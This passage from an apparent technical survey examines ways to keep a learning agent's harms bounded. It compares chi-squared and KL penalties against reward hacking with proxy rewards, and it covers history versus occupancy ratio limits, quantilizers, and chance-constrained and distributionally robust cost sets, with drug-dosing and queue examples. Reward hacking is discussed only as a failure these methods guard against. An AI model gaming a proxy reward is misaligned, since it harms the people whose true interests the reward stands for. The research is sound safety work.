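| Chi-squared, state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

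Any of these penalties is far better than none. Penalising occupancy instead of actions makes a large difference for glucose, where the action penalties do slightly worse than the reference policy. The difference is smaller for traffic and the pandemic.

The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared did better in all four comparisons on state-action occupancy, but in only two of the five on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties on state occupancy alone, and each divergence did better on two of the four tasks. The RLHF difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. Finding the best strength for each penalty requires the true reward, which a designer would not have. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared tends to work over a wider range of strengths, which is a practical advantage when the best strength is unknown.

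The tomato result needs some caution because the chi-squared agent scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 scored by an agent trained directly on the true reward. The agent trained on the true reward was supposed to show the best achievable score, so the choice of penalty may also affect how well training works on this task.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) compares penalties by how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Adding either a chi-squared term or the reverse KL divergence to the KL penalty left a smaller shortfall than KL alone. At high density ratios, the penalty with reverse KL is hardly stricter than ordinary KL, so stronger protection against rare actions is unlikely to explain its advantage. The paper's theory predicts both improvements from smaller constants in its learning bounds.

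*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the correlation assumption but trains policies directly against the worst true reward instead of using a chi-squared penalty. These policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and competitive returns under the actual true reward. A version for rewards that are linear in known features did best when the worst case was also linear. Since each version did best on the kind of worst case it had trained against, the competitive true returns are more informative. They suggest that the extra protection did not reduce true returns much on these tasks.

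## Costs that depend on a whole episode

Planning against a set of costs protects only against costs of the form the set contains. The occupancy limits above assume that each state-action pair has its own cost and that these costs add up. Some harms don't add up this way. Suppose a drug is harmless on any single day but damages the liver if a patient takes it ten days in a row. No cost per dose can represent this. If each dose has zero cost, the damaging course also has zero cost. If each dose has a tenth of the cost of the damage, nine doses spread over a year have almost the same total cost as the damaging course.

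Suppose doctors give a drug with probability 0.1 each day, independently, and an agent that replaces them gives it on all ten days of a course. The agent's share of dosing days is 1 and the doctors' is 0.1, so the largest occupancy ratio is 10, and any harm that adds up dose by dose is at most ten times what the doctors cause. But the doctors give ten doses in a row with probability only $0.1^{10}$, while the agent always does, so the ratio for that history is ten billion. If ten doses in a row cause liver damage, which counts as 1,000 units of harm, the doctors cause an average of 0.0000001 units per course and the agent causes 1,000.

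### Ratios of histories

A history $h$ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the last of these differ between the agent and the reference policy, so the rest cancel:

$$\frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_\sigma(h)}=\prod_{k=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\sigma(a_k\mid h_k)},$$

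where $H$ is the number of steps and $h_k$ is everything up to the choice of $a_k$. The one-step ratio theorem applies with histories in place of actions. If the cost can be any non-negative function of the history that averages at most 1 under the reference policy, the agent's worst expected cost is its largest history ratio.

A limit of $t$ on history ratios implies the same limit on occupancy ratios. To get the probability that the agent is at the pair $(s,a)$ at step $k$, add up the probabilities of all histories that pass through that pair at that step:

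$$\Pr_\pi(s_k=s,a_k=a)=\sum_{h:\,(s_k,a_k)=(s,a)}P_\pi(h)\ \le\ t\sum_{h:\,(s_k,a_k)=(s,a)}P_\sigma(h)=t\,\Pr_\sigma(s_k=s,a_k=a).$$

The inequality holds at every step, so it also holds for any weighted average over steps, discounted or not.

The reverse fails even at $t=1$. Suppose the agent decides at random, once at the start of each course, to give the drug every day with probability 0.1 and otherwise not at all. It doses on the same share of days as the doctors, and every occupancy ratio is 1. But it gives ten doses in a row in one course out of ten, a billion times as often as the doctors do. With history costs, two policies with the same occupancy measure can therefore have different worst cases, depending on how they spread their randomness over the episode.

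The designer can check a history ratio from the two policies alone because the transition probabilities cancel, whereas an occupancy ratio depends on them. A limit on the history ratio that holds for every possible sequence of states and actions therefore holds for any transition probabilities.

### Growth with the length of the episode

How fast the departure grows depends on the measure. The agent that played A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 now repeats its choice independently ten times, and the table compares its histories with those of the reference policy.

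| Measure of departure | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| KL | 0.67 nats | 6.7 nats |
| Chi-squared | 4.28 | 17 million |
| Maximum ratio | 20 | 10 trillion |

KL divergence adds up over the steps of an episode, while the maximum ratio and one plus chi-squared multiply. Total variation can never exceed 1, but by ten steps it gives little protection. If harm per episode is at most $M$, the agent's expected harm can then exceed the reference policy's by $0.90M$.

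The same products arise when statisticians use records of one policy to estimate how another would perform. Their usual method, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by its history ratio. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) points out that the variance of these weights may grow exponentially with the horizon, even in very simple problems. According to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), mild mismatch at each step is enough to make the mean squared ratio grow exponentially, and the number of samples needed is exponential in the KL divergence. For the agent that gives the drug every day, the KL divergence is 23 nats, so one would expect to need $e^{23}$, or about ten billion, recorded courses before one showed what the agent does to a patient.

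*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an example where only the history ratio grows. An odd number of states lie on a circle, and at each step the agent moves left or right. The recorded policy moves right with some probability $p$, and the policy under evaluation does so with probability $1-p$. In the long run, each policy spends equal time in every state, so the ratio of their state distributions is 1 everywhere, however long the episode. But with $p=0.4$, the mean squared history ratio is multiplied by 7/6 at each step and reaches about 5 million after 100 steps.

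The estimator in that paper therefore weights by occupancy instead of history. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in an MDP it is enough to reweight by the ratio of state distributions at each stage, whereas without the Markov property the best achievable error is generally exponential in the horizon. This reweighting also relies on rewards that add up over the steps. A designer who limits occupancy ratios likewise relies on the process being Markov and on harms adding up over the steps. An estimator that works well is no evidence that unlisted harms are additive.

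### One limit per episode, per step, or on occupancy

A designer can apply a ratio limit over $H$ steps in three places. The results differ in the drug example if the agent's stated reward is the number of doses, for example because each dose relieves a day of pain. The doctors give one dose per course on average.

| Limit | Largest multiple of additive harm | Largest multiple of history-dependent harm | Most doses per course, on average |
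|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on the whole episode | 10 | 10 | 2.85 |
| 10 at each step | 10 | 10 billion | 10 |
| 1.26 at each step | 1.26 | 10 | 1.26 |
| 10 on occupancy | 10 | 10 billion | 10 |

With one limit of 10 for the whole episode, the best policy is a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of the doctors' courses, ranked by number of doses. This top 10% includes all the courses with three or more doses (about 7% of the total) and some of those with two. Carey treats the simulated games this way, taking each "action" to be a whole policy and both rewards to be totals over an episode. The $1/q$ guarantee then covers any non-negative harm, including harm from a combination of steps.

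Carey's networks learned from the best episodes by copying their individual actions, which can break the limit if the network has no memory. In the drug example, patients in the top 10% of courses get the drug on 28.5% of days, so a network without memory would learn to give it with that probability each day, independently of other days. It would match the quantilizer's average number of doses, but it would give ten doses in a row about 35,000 times as often as the doctors do, when the limit is 10 times as often. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to draw a whole course at once or remember enough of its past actions to reproduce the pattern of doses.

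If each step has its own limit of $t$, the ratio for an episode of $H$ steps can reach $t^H$. A hundred actions that each come from the top 1% can form a history whose ratio is $100^{100}$, while a policy drawn from the top 1% has a ratio of at most 100. The designer can keep the episode within $T$ by lowering the step limit to $T^{1/H}$, which is about 1.26 for ten steps and $T=10$. But this gives up most of the benefit, because an agent that departs little on nine steps can't use the remaining allowance on the tenth.

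A step limit may not control additive harm either. The table's figures for it hold because a dose on one day doesn't change the next day's state. Suppose instead that there are ten doors in a row, and only opening the last one does harm. The reference policy opens each door it reaches with probability 0.1 and otherwise turns back. The cost is additive because it belongs to a single state-action pair, yet an agent that respects a limit of 10 at each door can incur it ten billion times as often as the reference policy by opening every door. The simulated diabetes treatment in Laidlaw and colleagues' work failed in a similar way, through small departures that added up.

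A limit on occupancy would stop the agent at the doors, because occupancy includes how often the agent reaches each door. Additive harm is then at most $t$ times the reference policy's, however long the episode. The limit does not provide this protection against the ten-day course of the drug.

### Repeated independent choices

A limit on the whole episode is the safest of these designs, but it loses reward when there are many steps. According to MIRI's summary of her paper, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The drug example shows one reason. Over 1,000 days the doctors give 100 doses on average, and the top 10% of their records average about 117. The gain over imitation is only 17%, compared with 185% over ten days. When many independent choices are added up, the mean of the total grows in proportion to their number, but the spread grows only as the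 square root, so even the best tenth of long records are close to the average.

Taylor's treatment of repeated choices avoids this by assuming a sequence of independent games in which both reward and cost add up. The agent can then quantilize each game separately. In game $k$ its expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's, and adding up over $n$ games gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_k]\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\sigma[c_k].$$

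The factor is still $1/q$, even though the history ratio may well be $1/q^n$. With $q=0.1$, the agent may give the drug on all 1,000 days.

That is acceptable only if the assumption holds, and the assumption has two parts. First, the cost of a game must not depend on what the agent did in other games, which is false for a drug that builds up in the liver. Second, the agent's choice in one game must not change later games. Otherwise, the reference policy's average cost is a poor guide to the cost in situations the agent creates. Kosoy's quantilal policies relax the second requirement by allowing actions to change the state and limiting how often the agent reaches each state. They keep the first requirement, since the penalty still adds up over states.

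The independence assumption is easiest to defend when the games involve different people or machines that share nothing. It is weakest when a shared resource connects the games, such as a patient's health, a bank balance or other people's patience. Games played at the same time can also affect each other. If a thousand copies of an agent each sell a few shares on the same afternoon, they can crash the market together, even if each copy treats its game as independent.

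### Adding memory to the state

A cost that depends on the past becomes additive if the state contains the relevant part of the past. The state can even be the entire history. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses such an MDP in a proof. In that MDP, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so a reward for one particular sequence can be assigned to a single state-action pair. Costs can be assigned in the same way. An occupancy limit in this larger MDP is a history limit in the original one, and the linear program from the earlier sections applies unchanged.

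Storing the history in the state can greatly increase the number of states. With two actions, there are 1,023 possible histories before a choice in a ten-step episode, including the empty one, and over a billion in a thirty-step episode. Random transitions increase these numbers further.

A smaller memory may be enough. The state can record the length of the current run of doses if the harm comes from consecutive doses, or the number of doses so far if it comes from the total. Either option takes ten states, and the agent's policy may also depend on the day. The table gives the result of an occupancy limit of 10 in each version of the drug example.

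| What the state remembers | States | Most doses per course, on average | Highest chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Length of the current run | 10 | 5.8 | 1 in a billion |
| Number of doses so far | 10 | 2.85 | 1 in a billion |
| The whole history | 1,023 | 2.85 | 1 in a billion |

Counting doses gives the same best reward as remembering the whole history, because the reward depends only on the count. But the guarantee is narrower, since an agent that satisfies the limits on counts could still concentrate doses on particular days, and those limits would not cover a harm specific to those days. In this example, the designer can avoid this without losing reward by choosing, among the best policies, the one that keeps courses with the same number of doses in the same relative proportions as the doctors did. That policy also meets the limit on whole histories.

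An agent that remembers the run length can give about twice as many doses as one that doesn't. The best agent gives the drug every other day and, in 82% of courses, adds a sixth dose by giving it on two consecutive days once. Long runs are as rare as the designer wanted, but the doctors give six or more doses in only about 0.015% of courses. If six doses in ten days are toxic whatever their spacing, the agent causes that harm about 5,600 times as often as the doctors do.

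The time step is another small addition to the state that can serve as memory. A dose might be dangerous only on the day before surgery, and an average over the course of treatment hides that. The estimator in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) uses the ratio of the two policies' state distributions at each time step instead of over the long run. A designer who adds the day to the state limits this kind of ratio. Adding a running total of known costs to the state turns the event that an episode exceeds its budget into a cost on the final step.

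Each of these additions also divides the recorded data among more states. A thousand recorded courses contain 10,000 daily decisions, enough to estimate how often doctors give the drug. But only one or two of those courses include five or more doses, and probably none includes six. If the designer uses recorded frequencies as the reference policy, the limit on a sixth dose will usually be zero.

To choose the memory, the designer needs some idea of how harm might build up, but doesn't have to say what the harm is or how large it is. The designer either lists the features of history that could matter or accepts the much tighter limit on whole episodes.

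## Random costs and sets built from data

A record of people's behaviour is most useful for harms that nobody has measured. If someone has measured a cost repeatedly, the designer has better evidence, because the spread of the measurements shows how far off the estimate is likely to be. The designer can then treat the cost function as random and limit the probability of exceeding the budget:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le D\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

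This is a chance constraint, and $\delta$ is the risk the designer accepts. The probability describes uncertainty about the cost function, which stays the same for as long as the agent runs. If a designer solves many separate problems at a risk of 5%, the agent will exceed the budget in at most about one in twenty of them, and in those problems it will keep exceeding it. The constraint does not limit the share of episodes that go over budget, because the sum inside the probability is already an average over episodes.

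### A margin for Gaussian costs

Suppose the costs are jointly Gaussian, with the nominal cost $\bar c$ as their mean and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a fixed $\rho$, the expected cost is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is $\rho^\top\bar c$ and its standard deviation is $s(\rho)=\sqrt{\rho^\top\Sigma\rho}$. The chance constraint therefore holds exactly when

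$$\rho^\top\bar c+z_\delta\,s(\rho)\le D,$$

where a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z_\delta$ with probability $\delta$. The multiplier $z_\delta$ is 1.645 at 5% risk and 2.33 at 1%.

The second term is also the support function of the ellipsoid of errors $\varepsilon=\Sigma^{1/2}u$ with $\lVert u\rVert_2\le z_\delta$. If the risk is at most one half, a chance constraint on Gaussian costs is therefore a robust constraint over an ellipsoid, and the same second-order cone program applies.

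In the three-action example, suppose the errors are independent and have standard deviations equal to a quarter of the nominal costs: 0.05 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.1 for C. Always playing C has a mean cost of 0.4 and a 16% chance of exceeding the budget of 0.5. If the allowed risk of exceeding the budget is 5%, the best policy plays C 82% of the time and A the rest, and earns a reward of 4.28. The earlier ellipsoid, which had to fit inside the 50% intervals and gave a best reward of 3.98, has a radius of two standard deviations, which corresponds to a risk of 2.3%.

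The best reward depends on the correlation between the cost errors as well as their size. Suppose the errors have the same standard deviations but a common cause, such as a scale that misreads every cost by the same percentage. Mixing actions then does not reduce the relative error, and the best reward at 5% risk drops from 4.28 to 4.09.

Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, credit the second-order cone formulation for Gaussian costs and known transitions to Delage and Mannor, who developed it for MDPs. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010) proposed chance constraints because worst-case sets lead to overly conservative policies. In the example, this can happen if a designer chooses an upper limit for each action's cost so that all three costs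 are below their limits with 95% probability. Each limit then has to be 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, and the best reward is 3.53. The extra caution protects against all three costs reaching their limits together, which is much less likely than the 5% risk the designer was willing to accept.

The Gaussian case is unusually easy, because optimising a percentile is NP-hard in general, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes, again crediting Delage and Mannor. A percentile can also serve as the objective. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) plans disaster relief under uncertain action costs and transition probabilities by minimising value-at-risk, the loss that the policy exceeds only with a stated probability.

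### Knowing only the mean and the variance

Measured costs often have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. If the designer trusts only the mean and the covariance, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality still gives a margin. To derive it, take the worst share $\delta$ of the possible outcomes and let $W$ equal $1/\delta$ on those outcomes and 0 elsewhere. $W$ has mean 1 and variance $1/\delta-1$. Writing $X$ for the expected cost $\rho^\top c$, the average of $X$ over the worst share is

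$$\mathbb{E}[WX]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\mathbb{E}\big[(W-1)(X-\mathbb{E}[X])\big]\le\rho^\top\bar c+\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\;s(\rho),$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The probability of a cost above this average is at most $\delta$, so the designer can use $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ as the multiplier.

No smaller multiplier works for every distribution with the same mean and variance. For the policy that always plays C, the hardest case at 5% risk is a cost of 0.836 with probability 5% and 0.377 otherwise, which has the required mean of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.1. A slight change to this distribution makes the higher cost a little more likely than 5%, so any budget much below 0.836 fails.

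An intermediate assumption is that each cost is sub-Gaussian, which means that its exponential moments are no larger than those of a Gaussian variable with a given standard deviation, so its tails are about as light. The table compares the three multipliers and the best reward for each in the example, with the sub-Gaussian parameter set equal to the standard deviation.

| What the designer assumes | Multiplier at 5% risk | Best reward | Multiplier at 1% risk | Best reward |
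|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian costs | 1.645 | 4.28 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Independent sub-Gaussian costs | 2.45 | 3.67 | 3.03 | 3.34 |
| Mean and covariance only | 4.36 | 2.75 | 9.95 | No permitted policy |

The difference grows quickly as the accepted risk falls. The Gaussian and sub-Gaussian multipliers grow roughly with the square root of $\ln(1/\delta)$, and the Chebyshev multiplier with the square root of $1/\delta$. At 1% risk, even the mixture of actions with the smallest standard deviation needs a margin of 0.38 in addition to a mean cost of at least 0.2.

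A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget, but not the size of the overrun. If C costs 0.4 with probability 96% and a million otherwise, always playing C still satisfies the constraint at 5% risk. By the derivation above, a policy that meets the budget with the larger Chebyshev multiplier also keeps the expected shortfall, the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes, within budget. With Gaussian costs, this average is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping it within budget requires raising the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.06.

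### Sets of distributions

Requiring the chance constraint to hold for every distribution with a given mean and covariance is an example of distributional robustness, in which the uncertainty set contains probability distributions over cost functions. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) analyzes several such sets for an MDP with a random reward and known transitions, and the same mathematics applies to a random cost with the sign reversed. If the reward can take any value, sets based on moments or on a $\phi$-divergence (a family that includes KL and chi-squared) lead to second-order cone programs.

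The result for divergences has a simple interpretation when the set consists of all distributions within a KL divergence of $\theta$ from a Gaussian. The set can raise the probability of an overrun from $p$ to $\delta$ only if

$$\delta\ln\frac{\delta}{p}+(1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-p}\ \le\ \theta.$$

The designer therefore treats this as an equation, solves it for $p$, and uses the Gaussian multiplier for that smaller risk. To guarantee a risk of at most 5% with $\theta=0.01$, the designer plans for 2.5% and uses a multiplier of 1.96. With $\theta=0.1$, the planned risk is about 0.27% and the multiplier is 2.78. *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Xia, Liu and Lisser, 2023) derives tractable problems of this kind for elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian, and for mixtures of them.

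A Wasserstein set contains the distributions reachable from a central distribution by moving a limited amount of probability a limited distance. It leads to a mixed-integer second-order cone program, which is much harder to solve at scale. This is probably because the central distribution is usually a list of recorded cost vectors, and the solver has to choose which of them may break the budget. Restricting the random cost vector to non-negative values also makes the problem harder, giving a copositive program for moment sets and a biconvex program for Wasserstein sets. This restriction would not help in the example of always playing C, because both values in the worst case, 0.377 and 0.836, are already positive.

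*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets of parameters, each with its own confidence level. This suits designers who can say how large an error usually is and how large it could be, but don't know its distribution. Suppose the error in the cost of C is at most 0.07 with 50% confidence, at most 0.2 with 95% confidence, and never more than 0.4. The worst distribution puts 50% of the probability at the first limit, 45% at the second and 5% at the third, which gives an average error of 0.145. The worst mean cost of always playing C is then 0.545, compared with 0.8 if the designer had used only the largest set. For a whole policy, the worst mean cost is the same weighted average of the support functions of the three sets, so the constraint remains convex.

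Means and covariances are estimates too. Varagapriya's thesis covers three moment-based sets with full or partial information about the first two moments, and derives convex problems that bound the optimal cost from above and below. In a simple case of partial information, the true mean cost of any policy is at most $\alpha$ estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean, and the true standard deviation is at most $\beta$ times its estimate. The multiplier on the estimated standard deviation then becomes $\alpha+\beta\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1.1$, it rises from 4.36 to 5.0 at 5% risk.

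### Several budgets at once

A designer with several random costs may want all the budgets to hold at once with a stated probability. This is a joint chance constraint, and it is harder to handle than a chance constraint on a single cost. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser point out that even checking whether a given policy satisfies a joint constraint involves a multidimensional integral, and that the set of permitted policies need not be convex.

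The simplest remedy is to divide the risk. With two budgets and a joint risk of 10%, requiring each to hold with probability 95% is always enough. Varagapriya and colleagues loosen this requirement by assuming how the costs depend on each other. Their Gumbel–Hougaard copula is a formula that combines the separate probabilities into a joint one, with a single parameter $\theta\ge1$ for the strength of the dependence. If the costs are independent ($\theta=1$) and the risk is shared equally, each of the two budgets must hold with probability 94.9%. With $\theta=10$, this falls to 90.6%, because the budgets tend to be exceeded together. The optimiser can also divide the risk unequally.

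They then replace each chance constraint with a stricter one based on what the designer knows about the costs. The Chebyshev version needs means and covariances, and the sub-Gaussian version needs independent costs. The Hoeffding and Bernstein versions need independent costs with known means and upper and lower limits. Each version gives an upper bound on the optimal cost and a policy that meets the original constraints. A linear program gives a lower bound, so the designer can see how much the approximation may add to the cost.

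In the Chebyshev, Hoeffding and sub-Gaussian versions, the multiplier depends on how the optimiser divides the risk, and the standard deviation depends on the policy. The product of the two is not convex, so Varagapriya and colleagues replace the standard deviation in each budget with a constant upper bound that holds for every policy. The agent then can't reduce the margin in each budget by spreading its choices over actions with independent errors. The Bernstein version does not need this step.

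The test problem is a queue whose controller sets the chance of finishing a service and the chance of admitting a new customer at each step. The aim is to minimise the cost of keeping customers waiting, with budgets of 11.30 for service and 11.35 for refusing customers. The required probabilities are all 90%. The budgets restrict the policy only because the costs are random. If the costs equalled their means, every policy would meet both budgets, since the highest mean costs of any action are 10.83 for service and 10 for refusing customers.

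The Chebyshev version had a solution in all 50 random instances of each size, but the Hoeffding version had one in at most three. Varagapriya and colleagues attribute the failures to the wide limits on the costs, and the numbers support this. The limits came from the smallest and largest of 3,000 simulated Gaussian values, which are typically about seven standard deviations apart. At 10% risk, Hoeffding's margin is 1.07 times that range, or more than seven standard deviations, while Chebyshev's is three. The lowest mean cost of refusing customers is 7.6, which leaves 3.75 for the margin, only about 4.2 times the largest standard deviation in the instances.

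Among the versions that don't require a known distribution, Bernstein's had the smallest average gap between the upper and lower bounds, perhaps partly because it can account for how the policy spreads its choices. It was also the slowest, taking up to 47 seconds on average with 2,000 queue lengths. The gap was smaller still when the costs were Gaussian and the designer knew that they were. Varagapriya and colleagues compared these bounds on generated problems and gave the solver exact means, variances and limits. They note that these quantities may be unknown in practice and suggest taking a worst case over them as well.

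Distributional robustness adds another difficulty. *A dynamical neural network approach* (2023) uses logarithms to rewrite the joint problem for moment-based sets, but the result still has biconvex terms, which are convex in each of two groups of variables when the other is fixed, but not necessarily in both together. Xia and colleagues solve the joint case for their KL sets with a sequence of convex approximations and a line search.

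### A set that almost never contains the true cost

An uncertainty set can provide a 95% guarantee even if it contains the true cost function with much less than 95% probability, so it can be far smaller than a set that must contain the true cost function that often. With 100 independent Gaussian costs, an ellipsoid must have a radius of about 11.2 standard deviations to contain the whole cost vector with 95% probability. A radius of 1.645 standard deviations is enough to keep any one fixed policy within budget with the same probability, although the chance that this smaller ellipsoid contains the true cost vector is less than one in $10^{58}$.

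This is because the policy's expected cost depends on the error in only one direction. The true cost can lie far outside the ellipsoid in the other 99 directions without changing the policy's expected cost. In that one direction, an error that puts the true cost below the estimate can't push the policy over budget, however large the error is. The guarantee therefore only requires that a half-space of cost functions have 95% probability and that the ellipsoid reach the edge of that half-space. In the three-action example, the ellipsoid with radius 1.645 contains the true costs with a probability of only 56%, but every fixed policy that meets the robust constraint stays within budget with at least 95% probability.

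Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, make this argument for MDPs with known rewards and uncertain transition probabilities. They give two reasons why confidence regions are larger than necessary. A confidence region's guarantee holds even for a value function that depends on the unknown true model, whereas the value function the designer computes depends only on the data. The guarantee also holds for all policies at once, although the designer will use only one.

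An alternative called RSVF starts with a few plausible value functions and builds a set just large enough for them. It solves the robust problem, adds the resulting value function to the list if the set is not large enough for it, and repeats. The loop may not end, in which case the designer can fall back on ordinary Bayesian regions. One test, with a single decision and 200 simulated datasets, aimed for a lower bound on return that would be wrong 5% of the time. RSVF's bounds met that target, while those from confidence regions were never wrong and so were too cautious. On two complete MDPs, none of the robust methods had any violations, so RSVF was still too cautious, though its bounds were tighter than the others.

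When the cost is uncertain, the designer can optimise over the occupancy measure $\rho$ directly, without such a loop. Since $\rho$ does not depend on the cost, an ellipsoid of radius $z_\delta$ gives the right margin for each $\rho$ separately.

Whether this shortcut is valid depends on whether the guarantee is Bayesian or frequentist. Petrik and Russell use a Bayesian guarantee, in which the data are given and the true model is random. A policy computed from the data is then also fixed, so the margin is valid even though the designer optimised the policy, provided the prior is right. In a frequentist guarantee, the true cost is fixed and the data are random, so the choice of policy depends on the same errors the margin is meant to cover.

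For example, suppose 100 actions have the same reward and all cost slightly more than the budget. The designer estimates each cost with independent Gaussian errors and accepts an action if its estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is within budget. Each action has just under a 5% chance of passing by mistake. There is about a 99% chance that at least one passes, and a designer looking for a low-cost action will choose one that did. Unlike a flat prior, a prior under which the actions probably have similar costs would pull the lowest estimate towards the others.

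The shortcut also fails if the designer reuses the set for many policies, such as one for each customer's reward function, and needs all of them to be safe. Each policy has a 5% risk of exceeding its budget, but the risk that at least one does can be much higher. A radius of 11.2 covers every policy at once. For 100 independent costs, a radius of about 8.3 is also enough, because occupancy measures have no negative entries.

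### Intervals from measurements

A designer without a trustworthy prior can build a set that holds for every policy, whatever the data suggested. Suppose each cost measurement lies between 0 and 1, and the designer has $n$ independent measurements for each of $N$ state-action pairs. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average at one pair differs from the true mean by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. By the union bound, the probability of such an error at any pair is at most $N$ times that. Setting the result equal to $\delta$ gives

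$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 pairs, 200 measurements of each and 95% joint confidence, the half-width is 0.144. The budget uses only the upper ends of the intervals, so the designer can drop the 2 inside the logarithm, which reduces the half-width to 0.138. Petrik and Russell describe the same combination of Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound as the standard way to build sets for transition probabilities.

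Because the entries of $\rho$ sum to one, adding the same half-width to every cost raises the expected cost of every policy by that amount. If all pairs have 200 measurements, the robust problem is an ordinary CMDP with its budget lowered by 0.144, say from 0.5 to 0.356. The robust problem steers the agent towards pairs whose costs the designer knows better only when the numbers of measurements differ. A pair with two measurements would have a half-width of 1.44, so the data give almost no information about its cost and the designer should use the maximum cost of 1.

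The number of pairs has little effect on the width because it appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 pairs the half-width is 0.163, although the designer needs ten times as many measurements in total. A smaller half-width requires more measurements of each pair, about 1,660 to reach 0.05 with 100 pairs.

For a single policy chosen without looking at the data, the same 200 measurements would give a much smaller margin: 0.087 if the policy spends all its time at one pair, and 0.009 if it spreads its time evenly over all 100 and the errors are independent. A designer can get part of this benefit by choosing a policy with half the data and checking it with the other half. The check's margins in these two cases are 0.122 and 0.012. The designer should not use a policy that fails the check, and trying many candidates on the second half brings back the selection problem. The designer can instead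 divide the 5% risk among a few candidates chosen in advance and use the reference policy if none of them passes.

The joint intervals require independent measurements within each pair, but allow errors at different pairs to be related. The small margin for a policy that spreads its time across pairs also requires independence between pairs. Neither calculation covers a sensor that always reads 10% too low, because taking more readings does not reduce that error.

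The assumed upper limit on a single measurement matters just as much. In the earlier case where rare disasters bring C's mean cost to at least 10, a sample of 200 plays will probably contain no disaster. A designer who concludes from such a sample that costs never exceed 1 will get an interval that puts the mean below 1. If the designer allows for costs up to 10,000, the half-width for 100 pairs is 1,440, and no policy that relies on these intervals can meet the budget.

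### Costs learned from people

Direct measurements may not exist for costs such as discomfort or rudeness, but people can judge or demonstrate behaviour. A common way to learn from them is to assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, $c(s,a)=w^\top x(s,a)$, and to estimate the weights $w$. The expected cost is then $w^\top f(\rho)$, where $f(\rho)=\sum\rho(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ is the policy's average feature vector. If the remaining uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $V$, the chance constraint is

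$$\hat w^\top f(\rho)+z_\delta\sqrt{f(\rho)^\top V f(\rho)}\ \le\ D.$$

This is the same Gaussian margin, but in feature space. With five features, an ellipsoid that covers every policy at once has a radius of 3.33, instead of the 11.2 needed for 100 separate costs. The smaller radius relies on the assumption that what people said about some state-action pairs also applies to others with similar features.

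If people only compare pairs of equally long episodes and say which is worse, the designer cannot learn the overall level of cost, because adding the same amount to every cost changes none of the comparisons. But that addition raises every policy's expected cost and can put all of them over budget. The designer therefore also needs some absolute judgements, such as whether a particular episode was acceptable.

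Demonstrations give absolute information if the designer assumes that they were within budget. Let $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_m$ be the occupancy measures of demonstrated policies whose expected costs are each at most $k$, and consider every non-negative cost function consistent with this. Linear-programming duality shows that a policy stays within $D$ for all of them exactly when

$$\rho(s,a)\le\frac{D}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,\rho_i(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s,a,$$

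for some non-negative weights $y_i$ that sum to one. This is the ratio limit from before, with the agent free to choose a mixture of the demonstrated policies as its reference. If the designer knows only that the demonstrations met the same budget as the agent, then $k=D$, and the inequality has to be an equality because both sides sum to one. The only policies with a guarantee are mixtures of the ones people demonstrated.

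This requirement is looser if the cost is a sum of features with non-negative weights. The agent then only has to keep the average of every feature no higher than it is under some single mixture of demonstrations, so it can take actions that nobody demonstrated. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that depend on anything other than the listed features, because the designer's uncertainty is only about those features' weights.

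### Harms that were never measured

All the sets built from measurements shrink as the data grow. With unlimited data, they contain only the mean of whatever the designer measured, so they protect against errors in measured costs but not against a harm like the blocked fire exit, which nobody measured.

The designer can add the earlier reserve for unlisted harms, $k$ times the largest density ratio $\tau$, to the Gaussian margin:

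$$\rho^\top\bar c+z_\delta\,s(\rho)+k\tau\le D.$$

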